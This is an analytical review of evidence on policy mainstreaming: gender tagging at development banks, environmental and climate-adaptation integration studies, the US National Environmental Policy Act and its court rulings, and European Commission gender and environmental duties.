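Few projects at four development banks left gender out by the time the banks evaluated their gender work in 2024 and 2025, evaluations that the think tank Center for Global Development (2025) compared. At the Asian Development Bank, the share of operations with some gender element in their design rose from 49 percent in 2012 to 99 percent in 2023. At the World Bank, it rose from 44 to 93 percent. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), the UN agency that lends for rural development, 44 percent of the operations approved in 2023 had gender equality objectives. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, has no comparable scores, but its evaluators saw meaningful progress after its first gender action plan in 2016, particularly in its work outside the EU.

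All four evaluations found that progress was broader than it was deep, and that design had improved more than implementation. The most detailed is the 2024 evaluation by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which covers a decade of the bank's work on gender equality. Its figures of 44 and 93 percent come from the evaluators' own scoring, not the bank's tags. They scored every project from 0 to 100, using text from its documents and other characteristics, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a project as gender relevant if it scored above 15. The results change with a higher threshold, and they differ again at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that works with private companies.

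| Share of projects, according to the World Bank's evaluators | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank projects scoring above 15 | 44% | 93% |
| World Bank projects scoring above 25 | 13% | 39% |
| World Bank projects scoring above 55 | 2% | 3% |
| IFC advisory projects scoring above 25 | 40% | 40% |
| IFC advisory projects scoring above 55 | 2% | 23% |

A World Bank project with a score of 20 or 25 typically counts how many of its beneficiaries are women. It may also consult women or invite them to training, but it does little else about gender inequality. Projects above 55 either have gender equality among their main aims or devote a component to it. The score measures what project documents contain, not what happened later. But when the evaluators read the project portfolios of eight countries, they found the same growth in projects that do little about gender inequality and the same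 shortage of projects that do more.

### How the tag lowered its own bar

The World Bank introduced its gender tag in fiscal year 2017 to become more selective. According to the Bank's evaluators, a project earned the tag if its design identified a gap between women and men, included an action to narrow it, and had an indicator for measuring progress. The tag was a yes or no, and the original target was 55 percent of projects.

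Several regional departments then set higher targets. The Middle East and North Africa department aimed for 65 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2023, and others went as high as 100 percent, though not always formally. People the evaluators interviewed said the money and expertise available to project teams did not keep pace with the targets. Some also thought that part of the bank's lending offered no good way to reduce inequality between women and men.

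Suppose a region has ten projects and enough expert time to do serious gender work on four. With a target of 55 percent, the experts can do those four well and find one or two more that qualify with modest effort. With a target of 100 percent, all ten must qualify, so each project gets less than half the time the four would have had. The tag also has no grades, so a project that barely qualifies counts as much as an excellent one, and the sensible response is to do the minimum on every project.

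When the tag was new, the share of tagged projects roughly matched the share that scored above 15. By 2023 it matched the share that scored above zero, so almost any gender element was enough to earn the tag. This could happen without anyone relaxing the official criteria, because teams and the people who checked their work still had to judge how much was enough, and the pressure to tag seems to have led them to accept less.

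The timing of the tag also mattered. Teams received it at the design stage, so experts spent most of their time helping with designs and little on the years of work that followed. This suited organisations that already prioritised getting loans approved. But the World Bank's evaluators found that some poorly designed projects achieved results because they invested in gender expertise during implementation, while some well-designed projects lost their effect because they were implemented poorly.

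The Asian Development Bank has sorted its projects into gender categories since 2001, longer than any of its peers, with similar results. *ADB's Support for Accelerating Progress in Gender Equality* (2024), by the bank's evaluators, found that staff had come to treat the categories as a scorecard. Some added "meaningless indicators", or components that did not suit the local setting, to get a good rating and approval. A 2017 evaluation had found that mainstreamed projects increased in every sector, while projects with gender equality as their main theme had declined since 2010. By 2024 there were more of these gender-themed projects, but few dealt with the causes of inequality. At IFAD, according to the Center for Global Development, the time and budget for designing a project fell as compliance with gender requirements rose.

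Several banks show the same pattern, so it is less likely that one institution's quirks explain it. But their findings are not fully independent, because the banks operate in similar ways and their evaluators consult one another. For example, a World Bank evaluator reviewed the Asian Development Bank's draft.

IFC's advisory work offers a partial comparison. Its target in 2016 was only 30 percent, and it concentrated on its most promising projects. The share of projects with the highest scores rose from 2 to 23 percent, but more than a third still had no gender element in 2023. The World Bank's evaluators think the lower target probably helped, but IFC also gave its gender group more influence, developed advisory services devoted to gender, and placed more experts in some regions. A low target is not enough alone. IFC's investment business had no corporate target for most of the period, and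 its gains were modest and mostly light.

### Never adopted, or adopted and diluted

The older evaluations mostly describe a commitment that agencies never adopted in practice. They had policies, but staff did not know the manual, did not attend the training, or dropped gender once a project had its approval. The recent evaluations mostly describe a commitment that agencies did adopt and then diluted. Nearly every project includes something about gender, and in most of them it is slight. (The two can overlap. The Dutch screening test was already a ritual that everyone performed in the 1990s.)

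The difference matters because each problem needs a different remedy. If staff ignore a requirement, making it compulsory and counting compliance should help. If they already comply by doing the minimum, more pressure may make the work even more superficial, and an agency would do better to raise the standard, cover fewer projects, or check results at the end. An evaluator who sees only that few projects do much for women could recommend the wrong remedy.

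More specialists may also reduce neglect without preventing dilution. The Asian Development Bank had only two gender specialists at headquarters in the mid-2000s, but 51 gender positions across the organisation by the time of its 2024 evaluation. The evaluators still described its gender expertise as stretched thin. They thought operational staff relied too heavily on the specialists, partly because gender training was not mandatory and many staff found the concepts confusing. The bank has since moved the specialists into a single division, and staff had mixed expectations of the change.

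Agencies actually used the tag as an incentive, so in one respect it supplied the evidence that Risby and Todd had lacked in 2011. Staff responded strongly. The World Bank's evaluators called it a powerful incentive and credited it with helping to bring gender into sectors that had largely ignored it, such as infrastructure. In Tanzania, the share of gender-relevant projects rose from 23 to 70 percent. This counts against the idea that staff neglected gender only because they were indifferent or hostile to it. But they responded to what the bank counted, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of test scores and teaching.

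Dilution had mixed results. At the World Bank, the share of substantial projects did not fall, and the average score rose. In a staff survey, 57 percent of World Bank respondents called the tag useful or very useful, and even staff who criticized it agreed that it made people think about gender. The downside is that experts spent time helping marginal projects qualify for the tag, and nobody has measured what they might have achieved if they had spent less time on this.

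### The missing comparison

There is much less evidence about changes in women's lives than about project designs. The Asian Development Bank is the only development bank that rates gender results when a project ends, but its ratings depend mainly on counts, such as how many women a project reached. Its evaluators found that water projects had brought more women onto the committees that manage local supplies. They also found that the bank often assumed, without measuring it, that better infrastructure saves women time, though this was the way its large investments were most likely to help them. According to the UN Evaluation Group, IFAD helped strengthen women's economic position, but its projects do not usually assess whether workloads and benefits became fairer. The World Bank's evaluators found that its staff disagreed about what counted as a gender result. Some meant a better project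 design, others a higher share of tagged projects, and others a smaller gap between women and men in the country.

The evaluations rarely compare mainstreaming with a dedicated alternative. Most assess how well an agency carried out its own gender policy, so they can show that mainstreaming fell short of its promises but not that a unit with its own budget would have done better. The agencies had usually kept some specialists as well, so the evaluators saw a combined approach. Both parts of it were weak, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to either one. The evaluations also cannot rank the causes, because poor leadership, thin staffing and missing incentives usually occurred together.

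The closest comparison is with the period before mainstreaming, when agencies ran separate offices and projects for women. Risby and Todd note that evaluators in the 1980s and early 1990s had found similar tools and difficulties. The Dutch aid ministry, for example, posted women-in-development specialists to its embassies and distributed plans for each country and sector. In 1991, evaluators found that embassy staff mostly knew the plans but did not use them, and project staff usually did not know they existed.

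## What did studies find when environmental aims were built into other policies?

The World Bank's evaluators could tell that its gender tag was being applied less strictly because the bank had written down what a project needed to earn it. Environmental policy integration has no such agreed standard. Scholars still disagree over whether it means giving environmental aims priority in principle, as Lafferty and Hovden argue, or only requiring officials to weigh them.

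### How much weight is enough?

According to Persson, Lafferty argued that some damage to the systems that support life is irreversible, so governments cannot trade it off against ordinary political goals. He also thought that integration would be no different from good policymaking if it meant only removing contradictions and finding solutions that suit everyone. The search for shared benefits could even draw attention away from the people who stand to lose from environmental policy.

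The weaker reading treats integration as a matter of degree, so a small change can count as a first step, whereas under the strong reading a policy is either integrated or not. Persson prefers the weaker reading as a starting point for research, partly for this reason and partly because the strong reading is in tension with democracy. But under the weaker reading, an energy ministry could consult environmental officials, share its data and commission good analysis, then choose the dirtier option to protect industry, and its policy would still count as integrated.

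Politicians often leave others to decide how much the environment should count. In the early 2000s, the Swedish government had set environmental goals but had not ranked them against its other aims, so officials had to settle the conflicts themselves. Sometimes a single civil servant did this.

Liberatore's 1997 warning about dilution applies here. She wrote that integration "assumes a form of reciprocity", and her standard of similar weight falls between the other two readings. Suppose a transport ministry plans a motorway through a wetland, studies the wildlife carefully, and then moves one junction. Someone who requires only weighing could call this integration. Liberatore would probably call it dilution, and Lafferty and Hovden would question whether the road should be there at all.

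### Many plans, fewer measures

Jordan and Lenschow (2010), in *Policy paper environmental policy integration*, reviewed the research and found that governments widely supported the principle, especially in industrialised countries, but disagreed deeply about how to apply it. Few practices were easy to copy from one country to another. Most observers believed that practice lagged well behind the promises, but the evidence was fragmented, and knowledge about outcomes was "very sparse indeed".

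Runhaar and colleagues later reviewed the scattered studies. They searched an academic database in August 2017 and found 97 cases in the 70 articles that reported on actual practice. Integration had led to outputs, such as an environmental objective in an energy plan, in 97 percent of the cases. It had led to outcomes in only 21 cases, about a fifth of the total. In 31 of the others, the original researchers did not seem to have looked for outcomes. Without those 31, the share with outcomes is about a third.

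The review also recorded how far the environmental aims had affected the outputs, on the scale from coordination through harmonisation to prioritisation. Of the 94 cases with outputs, 38 did not reach coordination, 34 reached coordination, 12 reached harmonisation and one reached prioritisation. The original articles did not make the degree clear in the other nine.

How bad these figures look depends on how the principle is read. On Lafferty and Hovden's reading, one of the 94 cases succeeded. On Liberatore's, 13 did, and most of the others are examples of dilution. On the weaker reading, at least 47 succeeded, and the number may be higher because a ministry can weigh the environment conscientiously and still change nothing. Runhaar and colleagues do not think the shortage of harmonisation and prioritisation proves failure, because the principle does not require the environment to take priority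 every time. They are more troubled by the 38 cases with no integration at all.

Some individual studies show how environmental commitments weaken. In one study of regional development funding, business applicants could define their own green profile by ticking a box to say their project benefited environmental sustainability. A study of British transport policy described environmental goals as "progressively watered down" between formulation and implementation, until it was unclear what they meant in practice.

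Researchers mentioned organisational structures and routines as a barrier in 44 of the 74 cases without recorded outcomes, conflicting interests in 40, and a lack of knowledge or guidance in 38. Conflicting interests fit the theory of competing tasks, and routines fit Biber's account of agencies that stay with their original purpose. The lack of knowledge or guidance fits neither, and suggests that some officials would have done more if they had known how.

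The review also compared the means that governments used.

| Means of integration | Cases with outputs | Cases that also had outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Management tools and procedures, such as reporting and checklists | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Voluntary initiatives from below | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Supportive organisational structures and resources | 47 | 14 (30%) |
| Economic incentives | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Information and communication | 47 | 11 (23%) |
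| Constitutional and legal provisions | 46 | 8 (17%) |
| Rules imposed from above | 64 | 10 (16%) |

Rules and legal provisions have the lowest rates, but these figures are weak evidence against hard incentives. Most cases combined several means, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them, and some of the numbers are tiny. The categories also don't distinguish enforced rules from unenforced ones, and a binding duty that nobody checks is not a hard incentive. It is still surprising that procedures did better, given the evidence on gender, where checklists often became rituals. Perhaps the agencies that set up reporting and checks were already serious about the environment.

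Results also varied with who was involved. Efforts that worked only across ministries, such as a government-wide strategy, led to outcomes in 1 of 13 cases. Efforts that worked only between levels of government did so in 7 of 36. Efforts that did both, or brought in companies and other outsiders, did so in 13 of 41.

### Preparing for a changing climate

Climate adaptation means preparing for the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves, and it depends on city planners, water managers, farm ministries and health services. Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues (2017), in *Mainstreaming climate adaptation*, reviewed 87 papers covering 140 cases of governments trying to build adaptation into existing policies, and examined what the successful cases had in common. National governments accounted for 39 percent of the cases and local governments for 35 percent. Housing, transport and telecommunications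 appeared less often than other fields, although what gets built there lasts for decades.

Mainstreaming led to outputs in 98 percent of cases and to outcomes in 51 percent. The outcome figure is much higher than the one for environmental policy in general, but the review defined outcomes generously, counting concrete adaptation measures such as embankments, early warning systems and heatwave plans. A city that wrote a heatwave plan could therefore count as having an outcome even if nobody there was any safer. If outcomes meant only changes in the world, the share would probably be lower.

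The reviewers also sorted the ways in which governments went about mainstreaming. Most cases used more than one.

- In 86 percent of cases, governments changed formal rules, plans or policy documents, for example by adding adaptation to the aims of a planning law.
- In 73 percent, they changed how organisations worked internally, including job descriptions, budgets and the layout of departments.
- In 54 percent, they promoted cooperation between departments or with outside bodies.
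- In 37 percent, a higher authority gave backing, such as money for the purpose or clear instructions about who was responsible.

Changing a document was the most common step, and support from above was the least common. The reviewers concluded that mainstreaming was often rather voluntary and dependent on local initiative.

The successful cases usually combined the first three approaches. The reviewers examined the four policy fields with the most cases and counted a case as a success if its outputs were effective. The combination was present in 90 percent of successes in environmental and natural resource management, 82 percent in crisis management, 74 percent in urban planning and 65 percent in water and flood management. It was present in at most 54 percent of all cases, because only that share involved cooperation, so it was more common among the successes. This doesn't prove that the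 combination caused the success, because a city that cares about flooding is likely to do all three things and also write a good plan.

The effect of support from above is harder to judge. Researchers credited political commitment with helping more often than any other factor, in 31 reports, ahead of cooperation with private companies, energetic individuals and events such as a flood that drew attention to the problem. But higher-level backing was no more common in successful cases than in others, and the reviewers suggest that several other measures together may make up for its absence. They still recommend stricter national or international requirements, with funding to match. It is reasonable to guess that these would help, but the reviewers' counts do not establish it, and the wider review of environmental integration found that rules from above did little to turn plans into measures.

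Where plans did not lead to measures, the most common barrier was poor coordination within and between policy fields, closely followed by a lack of money. Runhaar and colleagues infer that practitioners mostly know what to do but cannot do it within existing structures, and that neither knowledge nor money is the main problem. The inference about knowledge is plausible, since few of these cases mentioned a lack of expertise. It is less convincing to discount money, which was cited almost as often as poor coordination.

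Only 12 of the 87 papers covered experience with both mainstreaming and a dedicated adaptation policy. In most of the examples, the two worked together. In Germany, for example, local administrations used climate funds to employ adaptation officers, who helped other departments include adaptation in their plans. These cases cannot show whether a city would have built its flood defences sooner with a dedicated programme alone.

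### Strategies for a whole government

Some governments have gone further and adopted a single strategy for a problem, with shared goals for every ministry concerned. Candel (2017), in *Holy Grail or inflated expectations?*, treats these strategies as a form of integration distinct from, and more demanding than, mainstreaming. He found 18 studies of their results, mostly on the environment, sustainable development and food. Ten reported failure, six reported mixed results, and two reported that the strategy had largely succeeded.

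Most of the failures happened long before the strategy could have affected anyone outside government. Britain never put its 1998 plan for integrated transport into practice, and ministers returned to separate policies for transport and the environment. Sweden's national waste policy strongly emphasized the environment, but local planning hardly reflected this, and incineration plants spread widely. In Australia, politicians lost interest in a national oceans policy and moved on to narrower regional plans. Norway's nutrition policy is closer to a case of dilution. The government used price subsidies to serve both public health and farm production, and production came to dominate.

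One of the two successes was Swedish bioenergy, where output had doubled in two decades. The other was a set of programmes that combined nutrition with early education for young children. The study of these programmes was the only one based on experiments. In one experiment, researchers in Cali, Colombia, randomly assigned undernourished children to a combined programme in childcare centres, which benefited their development. But a childcare centre that offers both meals and teaching has little reason to neglect either, so this success is weaker evidence about an energy ministry that has to protect rivers even when that reduces power production.

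The other studies used much weaker methods. Nine of the 18 did not describe their methods, and eight described them only briefly, so Candel advises some caution about his own conclusions. He also notes that researchers have concentrated on failures. If they rarely study successes, they cannot tell whether the turf wars and small budgets they blame were also present in the successful cases.

### Evaporation or dilution?

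The gap between plans and measures is mostly evidence of evaporation, though the studies seldom establish when or why it happened. The evidence of dilution is narrower, consisting mainly of the 38 cases in which environmental aims fell short of the lowest degree of integration, the 34 that went no further than coordination, and individual studies such as the one on Norwegian subsidies. Showing that mainstreaming weakens a concern also requires a comparison with an earlier period or a dedicated policy, and the reviews contain almost none. A ministry that only coordinates its roads policy with environmental aims may still be doing more for rivers than it did ten years earlier.

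These numbers also depend on how the original researchers judged whether a policy was working and how the reviewers then categorised their descriptions. In the adaptation review, the effectiveness scores came directly from the original researchers' views of their cases, and only 40 percent of those papers used an explicit framework for analysing mainstreaming. One researcher might call a flood plan effective because the city adopted it, while another might call the same plan partly effective because it had no budget. The reviews cannot correct for this, even by adding more cases.

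Europe is over-represented in both reviews. It supplied 71 of the 140 adaptation cases, and 46 of the 70 articles on environmental integration dealt with European countries. Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and Britain account for 37 of those 97 cases, and most of these countries are known as leaders in this field. This probably makes the picture of plans too favourable. European governments produced 52 percent of all the outputs in the adaptation review but 70 percent of the effective ones. Effective outcomes, however, were scarce in every group of countries. So the gap between plans and measures does not seem to be peculiar to Europe, although the data from elsewhere are thin.

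The reviews also overlap. At least five of Candel's 18 studies, including the one on Swedish waste, appear in Runhaar and colleagues' wider review, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

Evidence from one country over a long period avoids some of these problems. Persson, Eckerberg and Nilsson (2016), in *Institutionalization or wither away*, followed Swedish energy and farm policy over 25 years. Integration became more firmly established in energy than in farming, where changes to the European Union's agricultural policy were shrinking the budget for environmental goals. They found that integration rose and fell rather than steadily fading or becoming secure, and they attribute this partly to the changing priorities of governments.

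Runhaar and colleagues think it is "probably a mistake" to ask in general terms whether a specialised administration or shared responsibility protects the environment better. They consider both essential, citing climate policy, which needs bodies such as Britain's Climate Change Committee as well as changes in energy, farming and urban design. Their view is sensible, but it is a judgement rather than a result of their counts.

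### A duty that courts could enforce

Almost all of this evidence concerns duties that ministries could neglect without much risk. The United States has more than fifty years of experience with a duty that outsiders can sue to enforce. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and many other countries later copied its main tool, the environmental impact assessment.

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must publish a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam or approving a pipeline. It writes a shorter assessment when the effects are smaller or uncertain, and it can exempt whole categories of routine work. The Act also created a small White House office, the Council on Environmental Quality, to oversee how agencies carry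 out this duty. This is a clear case of mainstreaming because the agency proposing the action does the analysis.

Agencies did not willingly adopt environmental impact statements on their own. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had its staff write the statements but allowed its hearing boards to disregard environmental questions unless somebody raised them. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that agencies had to consider the statements when making decisions and ordered the Commission to rewrite its rules. Without the lawsuit, the statements might not have affected any of the Commission's licensing decisions.

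However, the Supreme Court made clear in 1989 that the Act requires agencies to inform themselves about environmental harm, but not to avoid it. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, explains that judges ask whether an agency gave the issues appropriate consideration, not whether they would have made the same decision. The Act therefore gives agencies a strong incentive to follow the weaker reading of integration. They can lose in court if they don't consider environmental harm, but the Act doesn't require them to give it any particular weight.

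This may help explain why Biber found that the specialists hired under the Act had influence in some agencies and little in others. A duty to study effects was also not enough to change the Forest Service's course on timber. Biber credits much of the later change to the Endangered Species Act, which goes further and forbids agencies to put a protected species at risk of extinction.

Lawsuits also gave agencies a reason to write long statements, since an omission might lose them the case and an unnecessary chapter only took time. When a federal board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, its statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. Opponents sued anyway, and an appeals court ruled that the board should have examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

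The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new wells, that it had no authority over. It also held that courts owe agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers and in how much detail. The Court thought that judges had turned a duty to inform decisions into a means of blocking them. According to Waters, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since cited the ruling, along with earlier changes to the regulations, when it changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis.

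In 2023 Congress also limited most full statements to 150 pages and two years. In April 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, which since 1978 had given every agency the same binding instructions on what a statement must contain and how to involve the public. The Act still applies, but each agency now follows its own procedures. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, concludes that the Act has been "dramatically weakened" in three years, and finds it remarkable that people who want faster permits still prioritize weakening it further.

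Shorter statements don't necessarily weaken protection. If few officials read thousands of pages, cutting them may lose little and could free specialists to concentrate on the most important effects. The more serious risk is that specialists will lose influence. Officials find it harder to ignore a biologist who warns that a court will stop a project than one who merely disapproves of it, and that warning now carries less force. The loss of common regulations adds to the problem by giving agencies more freedom to define the duty that is supposed to constrain them.

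The courts are still working out when agencies must carry out an environmental review. On October 7, 2026, the Supreme Court heard a dispute over the US Air Force's plan to explode expired munitions on Guam, which raises the question whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires such a review. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the justices seemed wary of ruling that a local group could not sue until Guam's environmental agency had approved the application. A Senate bill would send more lawsuits against agency decisions straight to the appeals courts, which could shorten developers' time in court, according to Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*.

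## Why did the same organisation succeed with some cross-cutting duties and fail with others?

Lawsuits seem to explain much of the attention that American agencies gave to environmental reviews, but there is no similar group of agencies with the same duty and no lawsuits to compare them with. A better test would keep the organisation the same and change only the incentives. Pollack and Hafner-Burton's 2010 study of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws and manages its budget, comes closest. From the 1980s onwards, the Commission gave its departments several cross-cutting duties. It enforced some and relied mostly on goodwill for others.

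Pollack and Hafner-Burton assumed that each department has its own aims, and that its officials may see gender or the environment as irrelevant or even as a hindrance. They predicted that duties backed by hard incentives would change what departments produce, even if nobody had persuaded the officials that the duties were worthwhile. With only soft incentives, they expected departments to act if the concern matched their outlook or happened to benefit them, and otherwise to do little.

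To test this, they paired each of two duties with a related one that had harder incentives. They compared gender mainstreaming in policy with equal opportunities for the Commission's own staff, and environmental policy integration with impact assessment, a study of likely effects that departments must prepare before proposing a major policy. They counted the gender activities of all 41 departments and services, and relied mainly on other scholars' research for the environment. They also interviewed officials to check whether incentives explained what departments did.

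### Gender in policy and gender in staffing

In 1996 the Commission promised to consider gender in all its policies. It set up a group of commissioners and a network of officials, ran training courses and produced handbooks. The commissioners' group was supposed to meet every quarter but met only once in 2007. The network met three or four times a year, and most who attended were junior or middle-ranking. One official called them "the poor sods who have to go back and nag at the hierarchy". The Commission reported on each department's progress in 1998, then dropped the exercise. An official in the employment department said that gender would never decide whether a proposal succeeded or failed.

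The Commission listed 91 gender-related activities for 2007, and the employment department accounted for 40 of them. Seventeen departments had none and another 15 had one or two, even though the list counted internal memos and studies. Some of the 17, such as the legal service and the offices that run the Commission's buildings, make little policy. Hafner-Burton and Pollack's longer account of the two gender cases, *Mainstreaming Gender in the European Union* (2008), also gives separate figures for the 23 departments responsible for policy or external relations. Six of these had no activities and ten had one or two. The six included energy and transport, competition, taxation and the environment department itself.

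The Commission's efforts to recruit and promote women began in much the same way. It ran three programmes between 1988 and 2000, and set non-binding targets from 1995. An outside evaluation found that most staff did not know of anything their department had done under the third programme. In 1999 the whole Commission resigned over a corruption scandal. Neil Kinnock, the vice-president responsible for reforming the administration afterwards, used the opportunity to introduce a stricter fourth programme in April 2004. The Commission set each department targets for appointing women to senior management, middle management and other administrative posts. Each department had to put a senior official in charge, write the duty into that person's job description, adopt a plan and report every year. The personnel department published the results, and in 2005 it named 20 departments and services that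 had no plan.

Publicity was not enough at first. The Commission as a whole missed its targets in 2004 and all three again in the first half of 2006. Under Kinnock's successor, Siim Kallas, it adopted binding measures. Lagging departments had to explain their failures in writing, selection panels had to include a balance of women and men, and managers had to attend training. In 2007 the Commission met all three targets for the first time. Women received 35.1 percent of senior management appointments, 31.5 percent of middle management appointments and 54.2 percent of the others. One official said it was "horrible" for a commissioner's chief of staff to have to explain that their department was among the worst.

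This result is surprising because scholars had expected more resistance to a policy that threatened men's own careers than to gender mainstreaming. But women had also advanced under the soft programmes, and the share of directors who were women rose from 2 to 13.2 percent between 1994 and 2004. Those figures count women in post, while the later ones count new appointments, so comparing them cannot show whether progress sped up. The personnel department acknowledged that the gender balance of the whole staff was changing slowly.

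It is also hard to tell how much the binding measures added. In 2006, before they took effect, women received 35.7 percent of senior management appointments, slightly more than in 2007. The improvement was in middle management, where women won seven of the first 14 posts filled under the new rules. If their usual share had been 30 percent, they would win seven or more of 14 posts by chance about one time in eleven. EU enlargement also helped, since much of the improvement came from recruits from the ten countries that joined in May 2004, a month after the fourth programme began.

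Departments also did not comply fully with the programme's other requirements. They had to review their progress on equal opportunities in their annual reports, but only 20 of the 41 reports for 2006 contained any information about it. Eleven reports mentioned gender in the department's policies, though they did not have to. Among the 23 policy departments, 11 reports covered equal opportunities and 9 covered gender in policies, so the mandatory duty did only slightly better by this measure.

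### The environment: invitations and a review board

The Commission's first serious attempt at environmental policy integration came in 1993. Each department had to name a contact person, give a "green star" to proposals that would have significant environmental effects and assess them, and review its own environmental performance every year. Many contacts passed the work to subordinates, and a good number skipped the rare meetings. Departments decided for themselves which proposals deserved a star, and rarely gave one. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Environmental policy integration in the EU* (2012), the environment department never got the support it had hoped for from other departments.

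National leaders then tried to give the idea more authority. At a summit in Cardiff in June 1998, they invited ministers for agriculture, transport and energy to write strategies for integrating the environment into their work, and later summits extended the invitation to nine groups of ministers in all. The Cardiff process had the leaders' backing but no penalties. Some of the strategies did little more than describe existing policies, and many ministers thought their work was finished once they had written one. Sweden gave the process new energy while it held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2001, but that did not last. The Commission's 2004 review of progress came too late for the summit that was meant to consider it. In June 2005 the head of the Commission's environment department admitted that "the Cardiff process is not going anywhere".

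Impact assessment started in 2002 as a fairly weak duty. Departments had to lead the assessments of their own major proposals, and nobody could enforce the quality. They chose 43 proposals for full assessment in 2003 but had completed only 16 of the assessments by early 2004. The Commission then tightened its instructions several times, and in November 2006 it created the Impact Assessment Board, whose five members answered to the Commission's president. The Board reviewed every draft and published its opinions. It could not block a proposal, but in 2009 it sent back 37 percent of drafts, and departments had to explain how they had responded. The Board reported that quality had improved. It had an interest in saying so, but independent researchers who studied assessments from 2005 onwards also found a gradual improvement.

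The environment, however, gained little from this. In a sample of 13 assessments made after the 2005 reforms, ten covered economic effects thoroughly, while five considered the environment at all and only three did so in any detail. Some scholars thought environmental coverage had worsened. The Commission wanted the assessments to support economic growth, reduce the burden of regulation and protect the environment, but its instructions were much clearer about economic effects. Departments put their effort into what the Board checked most closely, as the theory of competing tasks would predict. Pollack and Hafner-Burton count impact assessment as a success for hard incentives, but acknowledge that it is less clear whether it helped integrate environmental concerns into policy. The case suggests that enforcement can leave a concern worse off if it rewards a rival concern more.

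Hard incentives worked better for the environment when the European Parliament used its power over the EU budget. In 1995 its budget committee threatened to freeze half of the structural and cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, unless the Commission adopted environmental rules for spending them. The Commission published a ten-point plan and promised an environmental appraisal of every project worth more than 50 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), and Parliament withdrew its threat. In 2000 the Commission threatened to withhold money from member states that did not comply with EU nature law, and the Institute credits this kind of pressure with better enforcement of that law. But the pressure did not make the funds green, and a decade later campaigners were still criticising them for supporting high-carbon projects.

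### Were incentives the reason?

Besides their incentives, the two gender duties differed in how easily compliance could be measured. A personnel office can count how many women a department appoints, but there is no obvious measure of whether a transport policy takes women into account. Someone has to study how the policy would affect women and men and judge whether the response is good enough. Hafner-Burton and Pollack acknowledge this difference, which officials had stressed to them.

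A Swedish case shows how hard that judgement can be for professional policy evaluators. In 2015 the government told an agency that evaluates enterprise and innovation policy to make its work contribute to the national gender equality goals, with no further instruction except to submit a plan. Sjöö and Callerstig (2023), in *The challenges in integrating horizontal perspectives in sectoral policy evaluation*, interviewed 17 staff, about half of the agency's evaluators. They found that evaluators lacked the knowledge to do this credibly, and that some doubted whether independent evaluators should serve a political aim. Ministry staff showed little interest in the results. Clearer instructions and an interested ministry would have helped, and both are partly a matter of incentives. But a published ranking would not have taught the evaluators how to identify a business subsidy's effects on women.

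The staffing duty was also narrower. A department largely controls whom it appoints, whereas a gender-sensitive proposal has to pass through other departments, ministers and national governments, any of whom can change it. Verena Schmidt, who studied mainstreaming in two Commission departments, found that some officials thought it unfair to penalise colleagues for results that depended on others. Another told her that promotion should depend on mainstreaming.

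Another difficulty is that leaders choose the incentives. Kinnock and Kallas wanted more women in senior posts, so they set targets and enforced them. According to one official, the commissioner for equal opportunities had not taken a similar approach to mainstreaming. The hard incentives may therefore partly reflect determination at the top, which could have produced results by other means. Pollack and Hafner-Burton think the EU's most important political actors chose weak instruments for gender and the environment even though evaluations recommended stronger ones. If so, such leaders might not enforce rules they had adopted reluctantly.

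Incentives also cannot explain why some departments did so much more for gender than others, since all of them faced the same weak ones. An earlier and more hopeful study, *Mainstreaming gender in the European Union* (Pollack and Hafner-Burton, 2000), traced much of the difference to each department's outlook. Departments used to intervening in markets for social purposes took up gender more readily than those committed to free competition. This is compatible with their later argument, because outlook can determine which departments act without being pushed, and incentives can determine whether the others follow. Persuasion did little to widen the first group. Five of the seven policy departments most active in 2007 had already been pioneers by 2000, and only education and justice had joined them. The soft approach had already had more than a decade to work, although its supporters say it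 needs time.

### Detailed law in the spending programmes

Some of these objections carry less weight when the duty concerns policy itself and the law varies from one programme to another. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined such a case in *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021). It chose five programmes that made up 66 percent of the budget for 2014 to 2020. These funded regional development, employment and training, rural development, direct payments to farmers, and the Erasmus+ exchange scheme for students and others.

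They concluded that the Commission "had not yet lived up to its commitment". The soft arrangements that Pollack and Hafner-Burton had described were largely still in place. No department had to name staff or a unit to support gender mainstreaming, and very few had anyone explicitly responsible for it. The network of officials meant to steer the work across the Commission had no authority to do so. The commitment had weakened in one respect, because the Commission replaced its formal gender equality strategy with a non-binding working document for 2016 to 2019.

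Impact assessments had not filled the gap. Only 6 of the 129 assessments that the Board's successor reviewed in 2017 and 2018 mentioned gender equality. The Commission replied that assessments should cover only significant effects, and that the reviewers had not accused it of breaking its own rules. Many of the 129 proposals may have had little bearing on gender. But the auditors also read eight assessments for major spending programmes, where gender was more likely to matter, and six of these neither analysed gender nor explained why not.

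Results were better where the law was specific. A regulation covering the regional, social and rural funds required governments to promote equality when they prepared, ran, monitored and evaluated their programmes. All 12 of these programmes that the auditors examined in Spain and Romania contained a gender analysis. Spanish officials had an expert body score urban development proposals on how well they took gender into account, and used the scores to choose between them. In one programme, Romanian officials gave extra points to applicants who included measures against discrimination.

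However, attention to gender weakened once the programmes were under way. The law required the annual reports for 2016 and 2018 to assess what governments had done for equality. The reports described actions but not results. The Commission argued that it was too early to measure results, which is reasonable for programmes that started late. Governments also supplied roughly what the law had asked for.

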